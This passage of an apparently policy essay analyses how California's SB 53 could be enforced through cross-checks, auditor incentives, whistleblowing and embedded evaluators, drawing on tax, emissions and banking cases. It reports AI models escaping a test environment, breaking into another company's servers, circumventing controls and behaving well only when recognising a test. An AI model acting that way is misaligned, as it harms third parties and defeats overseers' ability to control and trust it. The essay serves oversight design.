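| Releasing a model without a promised safeguard | Yes, if the model report describes the safeguards | No | Yes | If it tests the released version | Sometimes |
| Not reporting a serious incident | No | No | Yes | No | If the harm reaches them |
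| Never testing for a danger in a model kept for internal use | No | No | No | No | No |

The last row is empty because there is no test result to leave out and outsiders cannot try the model. An employee who revealed that nobody had run the test would contradict the company's account only if the company had claimed to have run it or promised to run it.

An empty row matters more than a large number of filled cells elsewhere. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities that each layer reveals a given evasion. The probability *P* that at least one of them does lies between two limits:

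largest *p* ≤ *P* ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … (and never above 1).

If one layer would reveal an evasion 30 per cent of the time, another 20 per cent and the rest never, the chance that at least one reveals it, *P*, is between 30 and 50 per cent, however closely the two layers' failures are related. If every entry in an evasion's row is zero, *P* is also zero. A regulator therefore doesn't need to know how often layers fail together to find an evasion that every layer would miss.

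The state needs a layer of oversight designed to fill this gap, and OpenAI has proposed one for a related gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026, after one of its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls. This would create evidence at a stage where the law now requires little. But the developer would presumably do the monitoring, so the evidence would still be company-supplied unless an outsider received a copy.

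The table's obvious weakness is that it includes only the evasions its author thought of. If a company finds a new one, the table lists no requirement that would catch it.

### Tax returns in Denmark

The best evidence that cross-checks work comes from income tax. In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds tell the tax authority what they pay each person, and the authority enters those figures on the person's return in advance. For other income, such as profits from self-employment, the authority depends largely on what the taxpayer declares.

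*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment run with the tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and left the rest unaudited. The next year it sent randomly chosen taxpayers a letter warning that an audit was likely or certain.

The audits showed that people had understated well under 1 per cent of the income that third parties reported, but about 40 per cent of the income that only they reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest. Having income that nobody else reported explained much more of the evasion than personal characteristics such as age and sex did. As the study's title suggests, many of the honest taxpayers may have had no opportunity to cheat.

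Earlier tax audits and warning letters made people declare more self-reported income. They had no effect on income that third parties reported, because there was hardly anything left to correct. Audits therefore achieve the most where no cross-check exists. If AI auditors have limited time, they should probably spend it on facts that only the developer knows, and use routine comparisons to check facts that customers or cloud providers also record.

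The experiment randomised the audits and letters, but not the kind of income. Some people may choose self-employment because they want to evade tax, so part of the difference in evasion between the two kinds of income may reflect who earns each kind. The difference is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it. Auditors also miss some cash payments, so the true rate of evasion on self-reported income was probably higher than the audits found.

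Danish tax officials also have an advantage that overseers of AI lack. Employers deduct wages from their taxable profit, so they have a reason to report wages in full, even though workers would prefer to report less. Nobody has a similar interest in reporting all of a developer's test results. A cross-check also covers only the items that somebody matches. When Ecuador's tax authority cross-checked companies' revenue, many of them claimed higher costs as well.

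### Volkswagen on the road

Danish officials receive their second record automatically, but for years nobody collected one for Volkswagen's diesel cars. From 2008 the company sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, in the official laboratory test. The cars' software could recognise the test, and it ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Repeating the test in other laboratories would have given the same clean result.

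In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their client, a research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, had hoped to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW stayed within or close to the limit on most routes, so the equipment and the roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results. Yet both Volkswagens passed the official test at the California regulator's laboratory.

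This was a nearly ideal cross-check because both measurements covered the same gases from the same cars in the same period, and Volkswagen had no control over the road measurement. But nobody was responsible for comparing the laboratory and road results, so the cars had been on sale for about five years before anyone did.

The discrepancy might have remained unexplained if a regulator had not kept asking about it. After the engineers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested the cars again and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its diesel models for the following year.

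A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test poses the same problem. Records of how it behaves in ordinary use might reveal the difference, but developers hold most of them, and an outsider cannot measure a model's behaviour in other people's conversations as easily as the engineers measured exhaust.

### When supervisors can detect little

If no outsider can measure a reported fact directly, a second requirement may still help by making a false report less profitable. Economists have studied this in banking. Under the international Basel II rules, a bank had to fund part of its assets with its owners' money, called capital, and the required amount depended on how risky the assets were. Large banks could estimate that risk with their own models, so a bank that understated it could hold less capital.

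In *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, Blum (2008) argues that when supervisors have a limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks, a leverage limit may be necessary to make banks report their risk truthfully. The limit requires every bank to hold a minimum amount of capital, whatever risk it reports. It is cruder than the risk-based rule, but it helps because a bank's report does not affect it.

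Blum gives two reasons why the limit works. First, the bank's owners lose only their capital if the bank fails, and depositors or the state bear any further loss. A minimum level of capital therefore reduces how much of a loss the owners can shift to others by lying. Second, a bank with more capital has more to lose when a supervisor catches it, because a fine can take little from a bank with almost no capital.

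A simplified version shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a risky bank ought to hold capital *K*, but can hold a smaller amount *C* if it claims to be safe. It fails with probability *f*, and its owners then lose whatever capital they put in. By lying they reduce their expected loss by *f* × (*K* − *C*). Let *p* be the probability that the bank survives and the supervisor both discovers the lie and punishes it, and suppose the largest possible penalty is the bank's capital, *C*. Honesty then pays if

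*p* × *C* ≥ *f* × (*K* − *C*), which is the same as *C* ≥ *f* × *K* / (*p* + *f*).

Suppose that for every 100 of assets, risky banks must hold 8 of capital and safe banks 3, and that *f* and *p* are both 5 per cent. A risky bank that claims to be safe holds 3 instead of 8. It gains 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 and faces an expected penalty of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, so it lies. If a leverage limit makes every bank hold at least 5, the gain falls to 0.15 and the expected penalty rises to 0.25, so the bank reports honestly. The lowest limit that achieves this is 4.

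| Probability of detection and punishment (*p*) | Lowest capital at which honesty pays | Is a leverage limit needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2 | No, the requirement of 3 for safe banks is enough |
| 5% | 4 | Yes |
| 1% | 6.7 | Yes |
| 0% | 8 | Yes, as high as the requirement for risky banks |

In the last line, supervisors never detect anything, so the limit has to equal the requirement for the riskiest banks, and the banks' reports no longer matter. The limit complements supervision but can replace it only by treating every bank as dangerous. Even at intermediate levels, it burdens safe banks, which must hold 4 or 5 instead of 3.

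The equivalent for AI would be a minimum set of safeguards for every model above some size, whatever risk rating its developer gives it. A developer that understated a risk would then avoid only the safeguards above the minimum. Size could be measured by the amount of computing used in training, as it already is for SB 53's other duties. That amount is easier to verify than a model's abilities, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

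### Declarations by English hospitals

Denmark's tax authority compares one number with another. AI safety is closer to the quality of hospital care, which an overseer has to judge by combining many indirect signs. England has had mixed results from cross-checking hospitals this way.

National Health Service trusts are public bodies that run hospitals or other services. From 2005 their regulator at the time, the Healthcare Commission, required each trust's board to declare publicly whether the trust met each of a set of core standards. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the commission checked these declarations. For each standard it gathered relevant data from elsewhere, and by 2007–2008 it had more than 1,700 items from 35 organisations. A trust that claimed to meet a standard, but whose data looked unusually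 bad, was at risk of "undeclared non-compliance". The commission inspected the 10 per cent of trusts with the most such warnings and a random sample of the rest.

The statisticians allowed for sources that tend to agree. They expressed each item as a distance from its expected value on a common scale, and recommended giving an item less weight the more closely it correlated with the others. Five items that always moved together would each get a fifth of the normal weight, and together count as one. An AI regulator could weight several reports based on the same company logs in the same way.

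The random inspections made it possible to test whether the cross-check helped inspectors find false declarations of compliance. *Using routine intelligence to target inspection of healthcare providers in England* (Bardsley, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) reports that in 2006 inspectors rejected 26 per cent of declarations in the high-risk group, twice the 13 per cent in the random group, and that the difference was statistically significant.

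If those rates held for all trusts, and each trust made the same number of declarations, the flagged tenth would still account for only about 18 per cent of false declarations, because the other nine tenths included many more trusts, despite their lower rate. The commission also had little or no relevant data on some standards, so only a random inspection could reveal a problem there. It used what these inspections found to choose better data for the next round.

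A later tool, Intelligent Monitoring, did much worse. Hundreds of patients had died needlessly at the Mid Staffordshire trust between 2005 and 2009, and a public inquiry into the trust concluded in 2013 that the new regulator, the Care Quality Commission, had to monitor providers according to risk. The regulator responded with Intelligent Monitoring, according to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*. The system combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and whistleblowers' reports, into one risk score for each trust.

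Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the scores with the results of 103 later inspections by large expert teams. Inspectors judged 78 per cent of the high-risk trusts to be performing poorly, and 81 per cent of the low-risk ones. The tool classified 47.6 per cent of cases correctly, whereas predicting poor performance everywhere would have been right in about 80 per cent. The tool did slightly better at finding the worst trusts. Inspectors rated six of the 27 trusts in the highest risk band "Inadequate", compared with seven of the other 76. The tool still missed more than half of the 13 trusts with that rating.

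Griffiths and colleagues could not establish why the tool failed. It gave every indicator equal weight, which may have obscured the useful ones. Most of the data described whole trusts, so it might not have revealed one bad ward. The inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable, or the inspectors and the indicators may have measured different things. The regulator may have used other information to decide which trusts to inspect first, which could have made the tool look better or worse than it was.

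The two studies are compatible because the systems did different jobs. The earlier system compared a specific claim by a trust with data chosen for that claim. The later one was meant to predict inspectors' conclusions from general signs, with no claim to check, so it did not meet the condition that both sources describe the same fact. The inspectors' standards and the data had also changed in the meantime, so the comparison does not prove that specific claims made the difference. But it does give AI regulators a reason to be wary of an overall risk score for each developer, and to start from statements specific enough to be shown false.

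Routine data showed signs of trouble at Mid Staffordshire before the inquiry. When Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted deaths after strokes at the trust, they found a strong suggestion of an increase from the third quarter of 2007. Such a signal is much easier to see in one hospital's graph, once one knows where to look, than among the 200,000 or more indicators the regulator was monitoring.

### OpenAI's frameworks and system cards

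Under SB 53, anyone can check a large AI developer's model reports against the safety framework it must follow. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, did this with OpenAI's documents in 2026.

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it classed as "High" risk in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's framework called for special safeguards in models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and so had broken its own commitments and the law.

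OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework was ambiguously worded and required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had clarified this in the model's *system card*, the report on tests, risks and safeguards published with it. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

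Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release.

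The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes a model that can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This may not contradict a claim that the model lacks long-range autonomy. The introduction also says that a user can steer the model while it works, and a model can work for a long time under supervision even if it cannot do so independently. Unless someone defines long-range autonomy in a way that outsiders can measure, it is unclear whether the two statements describe the same capability.

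The cross-check still partly worked, because it revealed both the High rating and the absence of the special safeguards. OpenAI argued in its defence that the safeguards were not required, so the dispute was about the meaning of a rule the company had written.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its official framework under SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of these, it defines three tiers of increasing danger. For example, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it roughly matches an expert on complex tasks and can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests.

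In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards instead used OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project does not assess loss of control. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment.

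OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and that it published its findings through its system cards and frameworks. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. Neither statement, as Forlini reports them, explains why the cards contain no tiers.

How much the omission matters depends on the category. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's system card for Astra rates the model "Critical" under the older framework. The definition of that level closely matches the third tier of the new framework, so a reader can work out the missing tier. Nothing comparable is available for loss of control. The system card reports that, in relevant tests, Astra was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as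 circumventing controls, but this comparison does not show which tier either model has reached.

The comparison revealed a probable gap in reporting. It could not show whether Astra was dangerous, because OpenAI wrote all the documents. If the company had assigned a low tier without good evidence, the documents would have been consistent and the Midas Project would have had nothing to report. Nobody pays the Midas Project to make such comparisons for the state. In February the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its November lawsuit followed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

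### Can a company write the discrepancy away?

One way a company that writes its own framework can avoid visibly conflicting with it is to make its commitments vague from the start. OpenAI writes in the new framework that it will estimate systemic risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It sets no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach there exploratory. It also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those that concern AI improving itself. There are honest reasons for this caution, since the science is young, but such limited commitments are also hard to breach.

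A developer can also explain an older commitment in a later document, as OpenAI did in February. Its system card then served both as evidence of what the company had done and as a guide to what it had promised. Courts and regulators do not have to accept such explanations, and a regulator who accepted every one would never find a violation. An explanation that appears only when a model is finished deserves less weight than one published beforehand.

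SB 53 also allows the company to change the framework, but a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law's minimum is to adopt a safety plan of the company's choice, communicate honestly about it and change it as needed. Because the versions are public, outsiders can check the new framework against the old one, so a company can legally weaken its commitments but can't easily do so unnoticed.

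The company cannot choose every part of the framework itself. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, so a large developer cannot avoid assessing that risk just by giving it no heading. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names the same four categories that OpenAI uses in the new framework, which also serves as the company's public summary under that code. The missing assessment of loss of control that the Midas Project alleges became conspicuous because OpenAI had to publish a document that followed an outside list. One requirement was able to expose a gap in another because the company had not written both of them alone.

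A fixed list of subjects is not enough without agreed ways to measure them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of a proposed federal framework, notes that loss of control, AI that improves itself and even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. The proposal would have a federal AI centre develop these methods later, together with the companies whose models they would measure. Until such methods exist, two competent, honest evaluators can give the same model different ratings.

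OpenAI itself writes, in its blueprint for federal law, that decisions on managing frontier risks should come from representative government and not from "private companies acting alone". For safety frameworks, this would mean that the state defines at least some of the triggers, in terms an outsider can check. It could require every system card to give a rating for each category the law names, or a reason for omitting it. It could also follow Blum's reasoning and require certain safeguards in every model above a given size. A disagreement about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy would then have mattered less, because the basic safeguards would have applied either way.

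## Auditors and insiders: whether those who see a violation report it

The Midas Project could make its complaints because it needed only public documents from OpenAI. Most evidence of a violation is inside a company, where the people most likely to see it are the company's hired auditors and its employees. The third premise is that these people report what they see. They may not, because they profit from silence or could lose their access or job by speaking. *Collusion* is an arrangement, paid or tacit, under which an overseer does not report what it sees.

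### The price of an auditor's silence

The economist Jean Tirole set out the basic problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a supervisor watches a worker for an owner. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker would rather hide, for instance that the job was easier than the worker claims. The supervisor cannot forge proof, but can hide it and claim to have found nothing. The worker will pay the supervisor to do this, up to the amount the worker would lose from disclosure. Tirole showed that the owner loses nothing by choosing contracts that prevent such deals. Under these contracts, the supervisor earns at least as much from reporting the proof as the worker would pay to suppress it.

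Suppose an auditor finds a fault that would delay a model's release and cost the developer $50 million. The developer can't openly bribe the auditor, but it can offer consulting work, and each dollar it spends this way may be worth 80 cents to the auditor. The auditor would then need a reward of at least $40 million for reporting the fault, but ordinary audit contracts pay nothing extra for reporting faults. A regulator can reduce the reward needed by making favours harder to give. If the auditor may do no other business with the developer, and the developer has no say in who audits it next year, a dollar of favours might be worth only 10 cents to the auditor, and a reward of $5 million would be enough.

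*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), by Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée, models an owner who can use two auditors to check a manager. The inside auditor is cheap but may collude with the manager. The outside auditor is honest but expensive, though the owner can deter collusion without paying for an outside audit every time. If the main risk is that the inside auditor hides bad news, the owner should have the outside auditor check the reports that found no problems.

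In a simplified version, the manager and the inside auditor share a gain of $50 million if they hide the fault. Suppose exposure would cost them $500 million between them, and an outside auditor uncovers a hidden fault 70 per cent of the time. To deter them, the owner has to check just over one clean report in seven, because at one in seven the expected penalty (1/7 × 0.7 × $500 million) only equals the $50 million gain. If the penalty is only $100 million, the owner has to check 71 per cent of clean reports. Outside audits can therefore be rare only where penalties are heavy. The result also assumes that the outside auditor is honest, which is unsafe when the audited company pays for the audit.

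### Random assignment and secret tests

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private environmental auditor each year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested an alternative. Of the 473 plants in the experiment, about half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how accurate these checks showed the readings to be.

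Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but 59 per cent did. If every violation they reported was real, they missed about 88 per cent of the plants that broke the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a plant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so incompetence cannot explain the false readings. The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for the whole state.

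This is the best evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks. Back-checks work well for smoke because a second engineer can repeat the measurement with the same instrument in the same chimney, but nobody can yet repeat a judgment about whether an AI model might escape its developer's control and expect to get the same answer.

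A guard who watches honest workers has nothing to report, and after a while may stop watching. The employer can't tell a diligent guard from an idle one, since both report that all is well. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes that the employer secretly ask a worker to misbehave now and then, and make the guard's pay depend on catching it. The guard doesn't know which misbehaviour is a test, so has to watch for all of it. If watching takes effort the guard values at $100 a day, and the employer runs a test on 2 per cent of days, the guard has to lose at least $5,000 for missing a test.

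A regulator could similarly plant a known fault in a set of test logs and see whether the auditor reports it. Unlike a back-check, this needs no second measurement, because the regulator already knows the fault is there. It is better at catching lazy auditors than colluding ones. A developer that helped to plant the fault could warn the auditor, and an auditor who recognised planted faults could report them and leave out the real ones. The regulator would therefore have to plant faults without the developer's knowledge, which is difficult in records that the developer keeps.

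### How many people can keep a secret

A company has less control over its employees' loyalty than over its choice of auditor. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016), Henrik Kleven, Claus Thustrup Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez, three of the economists behind the Danish tax experiment, use this to explain why large firms rarely evade taxes on wages. In their model, a firm and its employees could all gain by underreporting wages. But the firm needs accurate books to run its business, and many employees see them. Any of those employees can end the scheme by revealing the books, whether for a reward, out of conscience, after a quarrel or by mistake. The more people know, the more likely this is, so a large firm may report truthfully even if audits are rare and fines are low.

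If each of *n* people who know a secret has an independent chance *p* of disclosing it, the probability that nobody does is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1 per cent, a secret shared by 20 people has an 82 per cent chance of being kept, and one shared by 200 people has a 13 per cent chance. At 69 people, the odds are about even.

The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to speak. In practice, colleagues share a culture, a manager and often a stake in the company's share price. Suppose that in half of companies nobody would speak, and in the other half each person has a 2 per cent chance of doing so. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that 200 people keep a secret is now 51 per cent.

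A disclosure must be credible to be effective. An employee's account of an ambiguous safety test is easier to dispute than a payroll ledger showing what a worker earned. If each insider has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing a violation, and only one disclosure in four convinces anyone, the chance per person of an effective disclosure is 0.25 per cent. Fear of retaliation has the same effect if it makes insiders a quarter as likely to speak.

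| People who know | Secret holds: 1% each, independent | Secret holds: half of companies silent, 2% each in the rest | Secret holds: 0.25% each, through disbelief or fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 83% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 51% | 61% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 50% | 8% |

If disbelief and fear each cut a person's chance of speaking to a quarter, a secret among 200 people holds with probability 88 per cent, which is safer than a secret among 20 in the simple calculation. The company can also keep *n* down by limiting a damaging result to a small team, and AI developers have good security reasons for doing this with many results anyway. However, the simple calculation leaves out time, which works against the company. If each of 20 people has a 1 per cent chance of speaking every year, the secret lasts five years with probability 37 per cent.

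*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees accounted for about 17 per cent of detections, the media and industry regulators for 13 per cent each, auditors for 10 per cent and the securities regulator for 7 per cent. Employees exposed more frauds than auditors did, although auditors had a legal duty to examine the companies' accounts and employees did not.

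In 82 per cent of the cases where an employee who exposed a fraud was publicly named, the employee said that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where US law often gives a share of the recovered money to people who expose fraud against the government, employees uncovered 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference. Even in health care, employees uncovered fewer than half of the frauds in the study, which could not count frauds that nobody exposed.

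### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

AI auditing is new enough that governments can still settle these questions before habits form. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels, based on how far readers can trust an audit. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they have more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because the top two are not yet feasible.

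Audits at the recommended levels would therefore not rule out deception of the auditor by the company. To address the auditor's own motives, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also want a body to audit the auditors, and urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Several contributors work for organisations that already evaluate models, so they know the problems at first hand and also have a stake in how the field develops.

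A developer could also create an internal audit department. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board, not to the managers whose work it checks. The team could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the decisions of the people in charge. Tests of a model give the most direct evidence of danger, but their results go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheaper, and their conclusions last longer.

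Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that an in-house team reduces the risk of leaks but raises more doubts about independence than an outside firm does. They suggest having an internal chief auditor work with outside specialists. In Kofman and Lawarrée's terms, the internal team is the cheap, well-informed auditor whose clean reports someone else should sometimes check. If an internal auditor reports a violation only to the board, the board can still keep it quiet.

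The sharpest dispute over auditors' incentives is about competition between them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, proposes that the state set safety standards and license independent organisations to certify that developers meet them. Certified developers would gain some protection from liability. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that developers would choose the fastest, cheapest and least demanding certifier. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Like Freedman's certifiers, the agencies had government approval, but the penalties for inaccurate ratings came years later and never threatened their survival, while strictness would have lost them customers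 immediately.

Freedman's design lets the state withdraw the licence of a certifier that fails to deliver safety. This threat works only if failures become visible in time, and a certifier might approve dangerous models for years before one does serious harm. Scholl also rejects random assignment as a remedy, because it would remove the competition that is supposed to make certifiers improve their methods.

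The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial answer to this last objection. Its auditors didn't compete for clients, but in the second year they earned more for accuracy. A state could likewise assign certifiers at random and pay more to those whose findings hold up in back-checks or planted tests. That would reward better methods without letting developers choose their certifiers. It would be easiest for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a promised safeguard is switched on, and hardest for the forecasts of catastrophic risk that matter most. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute. Without such claims, an auditor could please a client without lying, by describing ambiguous evidence as reassuring.

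### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Evaluators who can search a company's systems themselves depend less on what it chooses to hand over but more on its goodwill, because the company can end the arrangement.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that the two companies were already business partners, with a joint group under a deal they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they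 assess. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for funding, access and reporting were unsettled, and said it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

No one has accused Faculty of softening a finding, and its chief executive has said that evaluators' independence is critical. But Accenture has a commercial partnership to protect as well as an audit fee, and in Tirole's model both add to the price of its silence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that the partnership may be a small part of its revenue, which would satisfy that test, but the partnership can still matter a great deal to the people who manage the account.

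The next disagreement was over who decides what evaluators may publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in September that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over evaluators' publications because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carried the report, the measures under discussion included having company staff observe embedded teams at work. Employees would presumably speak less freely to evaluators in front of a colleague.

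Both companies disputed the account, at least in part. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but in AI the information they cover is often the evidence of risk.

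On 15 October Anthropic published its terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- Those in the third have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

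Only METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, was in the third tier. Six of its staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings.

New evaluators in the first tier have a reason to be careful about criticizing the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in that tier while it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. An evaluator in that position could reasonably worry that a harsh review would count against it, even if the company had no such intention.

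METR has itself described this kind of pressure. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that apart from redactions they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that their judgments in drafting and redacting were affected by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. Nobody paid them for silence, but their wish to protect future oversight still gave them a reason to write more gently.

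METR's record with Anthropic is better evidence that an outside reviewer will publish unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

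The November review compared Anthropic's public August report with a private version that METR had read but the public could not. The public report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The private version also described the estimate as more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public statement was not false on these figures, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was, and METR, which had both versions, pointed this out.

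Readers have to take much of this on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators could say that redactions existed and whether a finding depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

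The defence is reasonable, but it means that a second evaluator would need the same access to check whether METR was right. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. It is therefore less exposed to Tirole's problem than a paid auditor. A state could reduce the remaining dependence on developers by guaranteeing access in law, so that evaluators could publish bad news without losing it.

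### Protection for whistleblowers

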